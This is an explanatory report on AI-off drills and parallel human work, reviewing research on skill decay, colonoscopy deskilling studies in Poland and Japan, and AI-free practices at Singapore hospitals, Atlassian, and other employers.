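# AI-off drills and parallel human work in knowledge organizations

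## Why organizations consider working without AI on purpose

An AI-off drill is a planned period in which staff do real or realistic work with their AI tools switched off. It is the simplest of several practices that hospitals, software companies, insurers and other employers have begun to consider for expert staff who now work with AI all day. The aim is to keep staff skilled enough to do the job, or at least judge it, when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying on AI too much.

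Insurance illustrates the problem well because the work is ordinary and much of it already runs through software. A hypothetical team of eight claims analysts used to open each file, read the policy and the medical notes, decide what the insurer owed and write the assessment. Now an AI system drafts every assessment, and an analyst reads the draft, changes a line or two and signs. Actual practice is not far behind. Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026) lists coverage checks, first-pass medical summaries and the detection of duplicate claims among the tasks that insurers are automating, and Swift (2026), in *GenAI*, describes claims teams that use AI to sort incoming material and summarize large files. If the AI went down for a week after a year of working this way, what could the eight analysts still do?

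An insurer's usual figures, such as files closed per day and complaints per thousand claims, measure the analyst and the AI together, so they do not show how well the analyst would work alone. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI at work, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) argue that good performance with AI does not prove that people have kept their competence, and that organizations should measure unassisted competence separately.

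Accountants at an IT service firm lost skills after relying on software much simpler than today's AI. For more than a decade, a program had automated their accounting for fixed assets (long-lived property such as equipment). *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that when management discontinued the program, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same case, describes a loop in which reliance on the software makes staff complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does and to their own competence. As their understanding weakens, they rely on the software more. One accountant said of automated work, "You don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." Both workers and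 managers can fail to notice the loss of skill.

### How unused skill fades

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates today's AI tools. It describes the operators of automated industrial plants, whose remaining job was to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore now be an inexperienced one, yet operators have to take over when the process is going wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. Bainbridge also passed on a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later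 generations of operators would not have those skills.

The usual reference on how fast unused skills fade is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in that meta-analysis had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) less than a day after training, but 1.40 standard deviations after a year or more without using the skill. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would take an average performer down to about the eighth percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

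The loss was larger for cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than for physical ones (0.75), and larger for tasks scored on accuracy (1.02) than for tasks scored on speed (0.33). Claims assessment is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so it falls in the group with the larger loss in both comparisons.

Repetition probably helps explain why people lose judgement faster than physical skill when they stop practising, and accuracy faster than speed. Someone practising a physical skill such as typing repeats the same movements hundreds of times in a session, until the sequence needs little attention. A judgement often depends on recalling one particular piece of knowledge, such as how a policy treats slow water damage, which an analyst may need only twice a year even in normal times. Arthur and colleagues proposed that learners reach their ceiling in accuracy early in training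 and mistake this for mastery. Speed keeps improving with practice for much longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a simulator study with a similar result, in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires.

The one-year figure is less certain than it looks, because only 2% of the data points in the 1998 analysis, about four, came from gaps of more than a year, and half came from gaps of a week or less. Tatel also doubts that losses of speed and accuracy are comparable, since people can slow down to be more accurate. A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and put the half-life of what people gain in training at about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. But it covers only skills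 with a motor component, such as surgical procedures, so it isn't a reliable guide to how quickly a claims team would lose its skills.

A bigger gap between this research and the claims team is that people in the retention studies mostly stopped doing the task altogether, whereas the analysts read assessments all day. Reading drafts surely preserves some knowledge, such as the vocabulary of the policies, but it gives no practice at looking at a file without a draft and deciding what matters in it. Most of the practices described below are motivated by the open question of how much of a skill people keep when they only review work. One reason to take that question seriously is the evidence that unaided detection in colonoscopy fell after hospitals introduced AI.

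### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, as in the accounting firm. A recruit who joins the claims team after the AI arrives faces never-skilling, which means never developing the skill because the AI does the work that earlier recruits learned from. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced both terms along with a third, mis-skilling, for people who absorb the AI's mistakes as if they were knowledge.

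In the best-known experiment on never-skilling, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI. The group that had coded by hand averaged 67% and the AI group 50%, with no significant difference in how long the tasks took. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reported that the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI output needs most. Some developers in the AI group did well, typically those who asked for explanations or put only conceptual questions to the assistant, but these subgroups had between two and seven people each and were not randomly assigned. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, the experiment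 did not measure what developers would know after a year on the job.

Longer studies have mixed results. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a task without AI three months later, seniors who had used AI did better than seniors who had not, but juniors who had used it showed no gain on average. Customer-support agents, however, kept part of their productivity gains during outages of their AI assistant, which had been trained on top performers' replies. This suggests that people can learn from such a tool, and that the concern about juniors applies only to particular ways of working with it.

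Insurers may be hiring few junior claims adjusters. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports that job postings for the role have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs in general. Cost pressure and a wider hiring slowdown may explain part of the drop.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking, and it can occur without any loss of skill. An analyst with twenty years' experience may sign a draft that contains the wrong policy limit, even though she would have got the limit right herself. Gan and Gan, summarizing earlier research, note that experts are as prone to this as anyone and that training and instructions have not prevented it. An AI-off day cannot reveal automation bias, because there is no advice to defer to. Regular practice without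 AI may help a veteran who is getting rusty, but a recruit who never learned the work needs teaching first and, until then, will mostly produce bad assessments on a day without AI.

### The practices, and what each is good for

The simplest AI-off drill is an unassisted shift, in which the eight analysts write their own assessments for a morning or a day. Bainbridge had already suggested that plant operators take hands-on control "for a short period in each shift", with simulators as the fallback if managers found the idea laughable. In parallel human work, the AI keeps running while an analyst assesses the same claim independently, and someone compares the results. In blind re-analysis, a person redoes a finished file without seeing the AI's or a colleague's answer. In a reliance drill, someone puts a deliberate error into an AI draft to see whether the analyst notices. A minimum-practice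 rule requires staff to do a set amount of unassisted work in each period to stay qualified, much as airline pilots must log recent landings. Staff rotation temporarily moves people into posts where they do the work by hand.

An organization might have people work without AI to exercise a skill, to test whether they still have it, or to catch the AI's errors. Managers easily confuse these purposes, and a practice that serves one can be useless for another.

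If the claims manager makes Friday mornings AI-free, the analysts get practice, but the insurer won't learn how good their assessments are unless somebody checks them against a trusted answer. It also won't catch any AI errors, because the AI has produced nothing to check. The practice itself may be less useful than it seems. According to Claims Journal, algorithms handle the routine 80% of a claim file well but are unreliable on the remaining 20%, where the outcome is decided. Analysts under time pressure will be tempted to take simple claims on Friday and leave the difficult ones for Monday, when the AI is back, which would give them practice at the part of the job the AI does best.

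Blind re-analysis is better for detecting problems than for keeping analysts in practice. If the team closes 400 files a week and redoes 2% of them blind, each of its eight analysts redoes only one file a week, which is very little practice. But over a few months, comparing the blind versions with the originals could expose a recurring fault in the AI's drafts and, with enough files, show which analysts' skills have declined.

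Reliance drills test only how carefully people read AI drafts. An analyst who spots the planted policy limit may still be unable to write the assessment from scratch. The drill finds real AI errors only by accident. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. If a manager plants too many errors, analysts may redo every draft, and the AI would no longer save them time.

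Parallel work can serve all three purposes if the analyst works alone and someone follows up the disagreements, but it requires doing the assessment twice. Gan and Gan stress a different weakness in minimum-practice rules: hours of practice are easy to count, but the count does not show that the person can still detect the errors that matter.

### The case for letting skills go

The best argument against this effort is that some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite cursive writing after the keyboard and manual gear-shifting after the automatic transmission, and point out that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Grover, a physician, extends the point to people who never learn a skill. Grover thinks it is inefficient to insist that trainees do work by hand when a safe, regulated, automated method exists, and would rather medical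 educators decide openly which skills to give up.

Surgery has already faced a similar concern about new technology eroding skills. Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, a November report for Newsweek. He recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which work through small incisions, would be helpless when a complication called for open surgery. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he said. "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly."

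This account is one man's recollection. The feared gap closed because newer techniques replaced open abdominal surgery as the fallback for many, though not all, of the complications that had once required it. The change took 15 to 20 years, during which hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could operate that way when necessary. An insurer that has stopped hiring juniors might not have comparable staff to rely on.

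A more reliable AI tool can leave an organization less prepared for the tool's failure. In a mathematical model, Gan and Gan show that the better an automated checker works, the less an organization gains from each extra unit of human skill while the checker is running. An organization that only minimizes its expected costs may therefore keep no routine practice. Its reserve, the unaided skill it has when the AI fails, can then be smaller than that of an organization with a worse tool. This may be reasonable if failures are rare and do little harm, but terrible if a single bad week can do lasting damage.

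Penttinen's *Technology-induced erosion of skills* provides a useful test: erosion becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task that they no longer understand well enough to take over. By that test, the eight analysts need to keep only some of their skills. They don't need to be able to find duplicate claims by eye if the software does it better and a missed duplicate costs little. But as long as an analyst signs the letter and may have to defend it to the customer, the analysts should still be able to decide whether a policy covers a burst pipe in a house that stood empty all winter.

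## AI-free periods for doctors in Singapore and the colonoscopy studies behind them

In September 2025 a Singapore newspaper reported that a public hospital group was introducing "AI-free" periods so that its doctors would not lose the ability to work without it. Most proposals for AI-off drills in medicine come from people advising others to try them, but here a large employer has adopted them. There is very little public detail about what it did.

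At least one of Singapore's three public health care clusters, which are groups of hospitals and clinics, introduced AI-free periods, but public accounts conflict on whether a second did. Lee Li Ying's report in The Straits Times on 15 September 2025 described AI-free periods at one cluster. *CE Bulletin Sept 2025 Issue 46* (2025), a newsletter from the National University of Singapore's medical school, summarized the report as a story about intermittent breaks from AI. In a letter to the newspaper four days after the report, The Straits Times' *'Medical intuition' cannot be replaced by AI* (2025), a general practitioner praised "the healthcare cluster", also in the singular. But Ang (2025), in *AI-fasting*, an opinion piece in the same newspaper that October, credited both the National University Health System (NUHS) and the National Healthcare Group (NHG) with introducing the periods.

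The Dark Shadow Shrine's *Healthcare cluster rolls out ‘AI-free’ periods for doctors to prevent deskilling* (2025), a tutor's blog post that reproduces part of Lee's report, lists three AI tools the cluster was using. Since early 2024, it had used software that spots polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) during certain endoscopic procedures, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. SerenityBot, introduced in April 2025, suggested treatments for breast cancer. Since June 2023, the Champ chatbot had helped patients with chronic diseases track readings such as blood pressure. An AI-free period clearly makes sense for the polyp detector, and could make sense for SerenityBot if doctors wrote their own treatment plans. Switching off Champ would not exercise anyone's clinical skills, because its users are patients.

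Neither NUHS nor NHG appears to have published any results from the AI-free periods, or said which tasks they cover, how long they last or how often they occur. People outside the clusters therefore cannot tell whether the periods have kept doctors skilled or how much unassisted work the doctors now do.

On 13 October 2026, a missed security update to a shared network service disrupted all three of Singapore's hospital clusters for nine and a half hours, and hospitals had to reschedule about 4,000 appointments. The outage affected booking, registration, billing and the dispensing of medicines, so it did not test how well doctors diagnose without AI. A health minister said that officials had not linked it to any harm to patients. In *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore’s hospitals*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, Faye Ng Yu Ci argues that hospitals relying more on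 clinical AI need backup systems that go beyond manual fallbacks. Such systems are a reasonable alternative to drills for some tasks, but a second AI system would not help a doctor notice that the first one was wrong.

### The Polish study

Lee and Ang both pointed to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. As the doctor works, the AI analyses the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of how well a doctor finds adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

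Four Polish centres introduced the same polyp detector between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The trial assigned patients to AI or no AI by the date of their examination. The processor switched on or off automatically to match, so the doctors did not choose when to have help. This matters for AI-off drills because the doctors were already alternating between working with and without AI. In the period after the introduction that Budzyń and colleagues analysed, the doctors did 734 colonoscopies with AI and 648 without it, so 47% were unassisted.

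Budzyń and colleagues looked back at ordinary diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly three months before AI was introduced to three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger. Taken at face value, the fall means that doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before.

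The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more abnormal, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These lesions are rare enough that a study of this size could have missed a real decline.

Most coverage of the study ignored the results from the days when doctors used AI. With AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. Someone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would conclude that the software was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar problem affected earlier randomized trials. In those trials, detection was about 8 points higher with AI on average, but if the doctors had also become worse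 at working unaided, part of that difference came from a weakened comparison group.

The same numbers could also mean that something lowered detection on every day of early 2022, with or without AI, and that the software then recovered part of the loss. Less attentive doctors would produce that pattern, and so would a run of patients with fewer adenomas.

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he partly blamed over-reliance on AI. In a comment published with the study and quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", though the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests.

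### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres got the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison group of centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore be the cause. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with room for more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time.

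Workload may be a weaker explanation than those figures suggest. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones presumably filled slots that screening patients had used before, so the doctors' total workload need not have nearly doubled. Doctors do most of their looking while withdrawing the camera, and they withdraw it faster when hurried, so withdrawal time could in principle have provided a direct check, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

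The patients examined without AI also differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were younger (a median age of 59 rather than 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% rather than 38%), which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower in the second period without the adjustment and 31% lower with it. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases. People who had been on a waiting list could easily have been at lower risk in ways that were not recorded.

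The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, whose change was small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

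Regression to the mean probably explains some of this unevenness, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A group that does unusually well over three months has usually been a bit lucky, and the luck tends not to last. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates of centres that started low, and those fell slightly too. It therefore does not explain the fall in the average well, though it can explain why the best performers fell most.

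Osmani also asked whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months or had just changed their habits. Disuse is an unlikely cause, because the Polish doctors did hundreds of unaided colonoscopies between them while their results were supposedly getting worse.

A change in attention is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a polyp detector was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has learned to wait for the detector's marker may still wait somewhat when the detector is off. In that case, the doctor still has the skill but uses it less. This matters for designing drills, because more practice is the natural remedy for a lost skill but may not help with a habit of looking less carefully.

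In a reply to three letters in the same journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### A hospital with AI in half its rooms

The main opposing evidence comes from a single hospital in Yokohama, Japan. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed its doctors from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally, though not at random, between rooms with and without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, nearly three times as many as in the Polish study.

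Okumura and colleagues used propensity score matching to make the two groups of patients comparable. This method pairs each patient in one group with a patient in the other who, judging by recorded characteristics, was about equally likely to be examined with AI. They matched patients on age, sex, the reason for the examination and how well the bowel had been cleaned, according to *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study. The matching left 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.5% of the AI group and 32.4% of the other.

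Those two figures are averages over three years, so they can't show whether anyone was getting better or worse. To track changes, the researchers used cumulative summation, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. The steps are sized so that the score stays roughly level if the doctor meets the expected standard and drifts steadily in the wrong direction if their performance declines. The researchers checked the score in blocks of 50 colonoscopies.

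They also split the doctors by their detection rates before the AI arrived. High detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients, improved both in the rooms with AI and in those without it. Low detectors improved when they had AI, but their unaided performance did not change significantly.

The result for high detectors is more convincing than the one for low detectors. Researchers label doctors "high" based on past results, so these doctors should have slipped back a little through regression to the mean, but they improved. The same effect should have raised the low detectors' results a little, so their lack of change could conceivably hide a small loss.

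*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, welcomed it as the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. It also noted that the study covered one hospital, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI system among its researchers. The editorial wrongly described the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, which makes the two studies look easier to reconcile than they are. The Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists, found no significant link between detection and years of experience, and recorded the largest falls at the centres with the highest starting detection rates.

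The sharpest criticism came from Henry and East (2026), who pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection* that doctors in Yokohama had found more large adenomas and more cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. They also questioned the adenoma detection rate as a measure. A high rate used to mean that the doctor had inspected the bowel thoroughly, but software that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without any extra care.

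In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama researchers reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. They argued that these lesions were mostly too big for anyone to overlook, so the patients in the rooms without AI had probably been sicker to begin with. The reply puts high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%. Based on the counts, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but the difference in cancers remains.

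The researchers' defence raises a problem for their main finding. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, unaided detection rates there were inflated, because those patients had more to find. This would hide a decline only if the imbalance grew over the three years, and there is no particular reason to think it did. Still, the groups were not balanced on cancer, so they may not have been balanced on other things either.

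### Whether alternation preserves skill

The Yokohama doctors kept their skill, but regular work without AI can't explain why their results differed from those of the Polish doctors, who also regularly worked without it. The reply to Henry and East confirms that doctors in Yokohama did procedures with and without AI throughout the study. AI was in half the rooms, so their share of unaided work was probably close to the Polish 47%.

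Other differences could explain why the Polish and Japanese results differed. The Polish study covered about three months after the AI was introduced and the Japanese one covered three years, so the decline among the Polish doctors may have been temporary. The suspension of screening also changed the mix of patients in Poland halfway through the study, and nothing similar seems to have happened in Yokohama. The Yokohama doctors worked alongside people who had built the software and were studying its use, which may have made them look more carefully. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations. The change in patients seems most likely to matter, because its timing fits and it would also explain the low detection rate on the AI days.

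If the Polish decline was real, it weakens the case for AI-free periods. The doctors did almost half their cases without AI, on days they could not choose or avoid, and their detection rate still fell. A hospital that switches its AI off for one session a week gives its doctors far less unaided practice. But the Polish study had no group that used AI for every case. Doctors in such a group might have declined even more, which would mean that the unaided cases gave partial protection.

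If something other than AI caused the Polish decline, the evidence for alternation doesn't improve much. The Yokohama result could then equally mean that working unaided half the time preserves doctors' skill, or that polyp detectors don't harm skill and the unaided cases were unnecessary.

The decline in the Polish study occurred among doctors who already did a great deal of work without AI, which some of the published responses missed. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), for example, in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommended that hospitals schedule "deliberate AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation. They also wanted hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, which would at least show whether the practice was working.

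Another letter in the same exchange, from Levartovsky and Kopylov, proposed periodic AI-off sessions for trainees. The case for these is different and probably stronger, because the concern is that trainees may never learn the skill in the first place ("never-skilling"). The direct evidence is thin here too, and some of it favors AI. The Yokohama researchers cite a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who had used a polyp detector early in their training later performed better colonoscopies.

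A proper test would randomly assign doctors to use AI always, on alternate days or never, and then have all of them work unaided on comparable patients. Researchers would record withdrawal time to help distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of care. They would also need far more cases per doctor than in the Polish study, where doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor spends time under each condition, but no results seem to have been published yet. Newer studies mostly measure whether AI helps while it is switched on.

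That research gives mixed evidence on whether AI-free sessions harm patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients examined in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months later, compared with 0.21% of earlier patients. This is another before-and-after comparison, so improvements unrelated to AI could explain the difference. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a randomized trial at expert centres in which AI did not significantly improve detection among people with an inherited condition that raises their risk of cancer. An AI-free morning probably does patients little harm when the doctor is an expert, but it may do more when the doctor usually finds fewer adenomas.

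### What the European society asks for

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its position in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. It contains six statements on which a panel of specialists voted. According to the statements, endoscopists should be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, understand roughly how it works, and train with approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and related errors, and learn not to rely exclusively on AI when making decisions. The sixth statement, which 92% of voters supported, is that quality indicators such as the adenoma detection rate should be monitored before, during and after an AI system is introduced.

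The curriculum sets no quota of unassisted colonoscopies and does not recommend scheduled AI-free periods. It comes closest in the notes to the sixth statement, where Yuichi Mori and colleagues say that a hospital may consider removing an AI system if monitoring reveals unwanted effects, and that a "washout period" without AI might be needed to see how the system has affected doctors' own ability. They do not say how long a washout should last or how large a decline in ability should prompt action. The panel voted in February 2025, six months before the Polish study appeared, although the final text cites it. Mori, the lead author, also worked on both the Polish and the Japanese research, so the panel is unlikely to have left out a quota because it didn't know about either.

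The monitoring described in the sixth statement could miss a decline in doctors' unaided skill. Suppose a hospital's doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients, and the hospital then turns on AI for every colonoscopy. The rate rises to 32% and stays there. The hospital has monitored the right indicator before and during adoption, but it can't tell whether its doctors could still reach 28% without AI, because none of them has worked without it since. To find out, it has to keep some unaided cases and count them separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommended. This may be the best argument for AI-free periods on the present evidence, because even if they don't prevent a decline, they produce the only figures that would reveal one. A Singapore cluster that has had a polyp detector since early 2024 could compare its AI-free sessions with its records from 2023, provided that it allowed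 for changes in its patients.

Hospitals would still have to decide which skills justify AI-free periods, and opinion is unsettled. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills clinicians need to retain (Tanner, November 2026). In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) warned against letting fear of deskilling dominate the introduction of AI. They compared AI to the calculator, which has probably made people worse at arithmetic and freed them for more important work. They still wanted to protect "life-critical" skills such as resuscitation, possibly through simulation, but did not say whether finding an adenoma unaided is such a skill.

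## AI-free days in software and office teams

Software and office teams can try a day without AI more easily than hospitals can, because working more slowly doesn't put patients at risk. The best-documented example comes from Atlassian, which makes software for planning and sharing work. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, ran the exercise with about 120 people. Unlike the Singapore hospital clusters, Atlassian has since published instructions for other teams and some figures, though none of the figures measure skill.

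### Atlassian's Play and Pause Days

Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* is a guide for teams of 3 to 15 people. A facilitator picks two consecutive workdays, checks which AI tools the company allows and sets up a shared document. People keep their usual tasks and meetings on both days so they compare ordinary work.

On Play Day, everyone uses AI for as much of their work as they can, including drafting, preparing for meetings and writing code. They note where it helps and where its output needs heavy correction. On Pause Day, they do similar work without chat assistants, AI writing features or AI-generated search results. They may keep using tools whose AI features they can't practically turn off, and make an exception when avoiding AI would block necessary work. If they slip, they write it down and carry on.

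At the end of each day, everyone adds a short reflection to the shared document. The Pause Day prompts include when people missed AI most and whether anything felt better without it. The team then spends 15 minutes of an existing meeting comparing notes. Members sort their observations into "AI clearly helps", "Still a toss-up" and "Better without AI", and agree on one to three practices to keep. Each person also names one thing they will do differently. Atlassian suggests repeating the exercise monthly or quarterly.

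When the lab ran it, more than four in five people were tempted to use AI on Pause Day, and almost a quarter did so without thinking. Afterwards, 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use AI, and 92% felt more confident about when not to. Nearly half of the reflections from Play Day mentioned the effort of checking, correcting or rewriting AI output. Even so, people found their priority work easier that day and felt less stressed.

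These figures describe habits and opinions. How often a programmer feels the urge to use AI on Pause Day doesn't measure how well they program. The lab ran Play Day first, so participants had just spent a whole day using AI wherever they could, which probably made the urge stronger than it would be after an ordinary day. The 89% figure is not very surprising, because people gave that answer after a meeting held to reach a shared understanding.

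Feeling more confident is also weak evidence of better judgement. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) followed students and staff at a German institute who solved mathematical problems, often with ChatGPT. On the hardest kind of problem, 47.8% of answers were right, but participants' belief that they were right was about 35 percentage points higher. The final round had only 23 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

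Atlassian's lab does measure performance in other work. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) reports that reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. A Pause Day could include a similar task, in which the facilitator gives everyone a draft with known flaws and counts how many each person finds. The guide instead advises facilitators to present the exercise as learning and not as a test of anyone's AI skills. It includes a discussion question on what Pause Day revealed about "skill atrophy", but a team can't answer that from how hard the day felt, because work feels harder without a useful tool whether or not anyone has lost a skill.

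Atlassian also sells an AI assistant, Rovo, which the guide offers as one option for the exercise. According to Atlassian's *The Teamwork Lab*, the lab's research informs the company's products, and one of its featured articles argues that using less AI isn't the smartest way to cut AI costs. Atlassian therefore has more reason to help teams use AI well than to find out whether they could manage without it, though that doesn't make the Play and Pause figures wrong.

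### No AI Fridays

The website No AI Fridays promotes a weekly day on which programmers turn off their AI assistants, write code by hand, read the documentation and think problems through themselves. Even a quick look at an assistant is against the rules. The site's reasons include preventing skill loss, using fewer tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use) and enjoying the work more. The studies it links to are about the harms of using AI, and none tested a weekly day off as a remedy.

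The rule does permit AI tools that review code a person has already written because, according to the site, developers can learn from the comments. That is reasonable, but a developer who sends code straight to a review tool gets little practice at finding faults, the skill on which the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind. A team could easily fix this by having developers look for faults themselves before they turn on the review tool.

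The only adopter listed on the site is htmx, an open-source library for building web pages. The site's author, who signs as htmx's CEO, has "mandated" the rule there. The site has a joking tone, so it is unclear how many people the mandate covers, if any. Other companies may keep AI-free Fridays without asking to join the list, but for now the site mainly shows that some programmers want such a day.

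### What Boston Consulting Group found and advises

For a 2026 article, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 70 senior executives and interviewed a dozen other leaders at larger employers. Half of the executives surveyed said they were already seeing deskilling in their organizations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Almost 90% pointed to staff relying on AI output without challenging it, and 53% to slower development of junior staff. Only one in ten companies had an organization-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

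BCG sells advice on problems like this one, so it gains if executives worry about them. A bigger weakness is that the survey recorded what executives thought they had noticed, and nobody tested the staff. An executive who keeps getting bland reports can't easily tell whether the writers have lost the ability to do better or have just stopped trying. The Polish colonoscopy results left the same doubt about the doctors, even though the researchers had detection rates.

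The article's company examples are more useful than its percentages. A large Indian bank, which BCG does not name, holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month across all its business and support functions. Staff discuss case studies, work on design assignments, review how their teams are doing and hear briefings on their sector. This sounds more like an afternoon of training than a shift of normal work without AI. A credit analyst could attend all twelve sessions in a year and never assess a loan application without AI. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly hackathon that gives teams three days to build a working prototype without AI. That is real practice, but the hackathons are a year apart, and people in the skill-retention studies lost a great deal of skill over gaps that long.

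Shell requires its junior staff to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a baseline analysis on their own before using AI to refine it. BCG reports better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no numbers. Of all the examples, this one looks the most promising for preventing never-skilling, because the juniors practise as part of their normal work instead of on one Friday a month. Supervisors could also assess each baseline analysis as a sample of unaided work.

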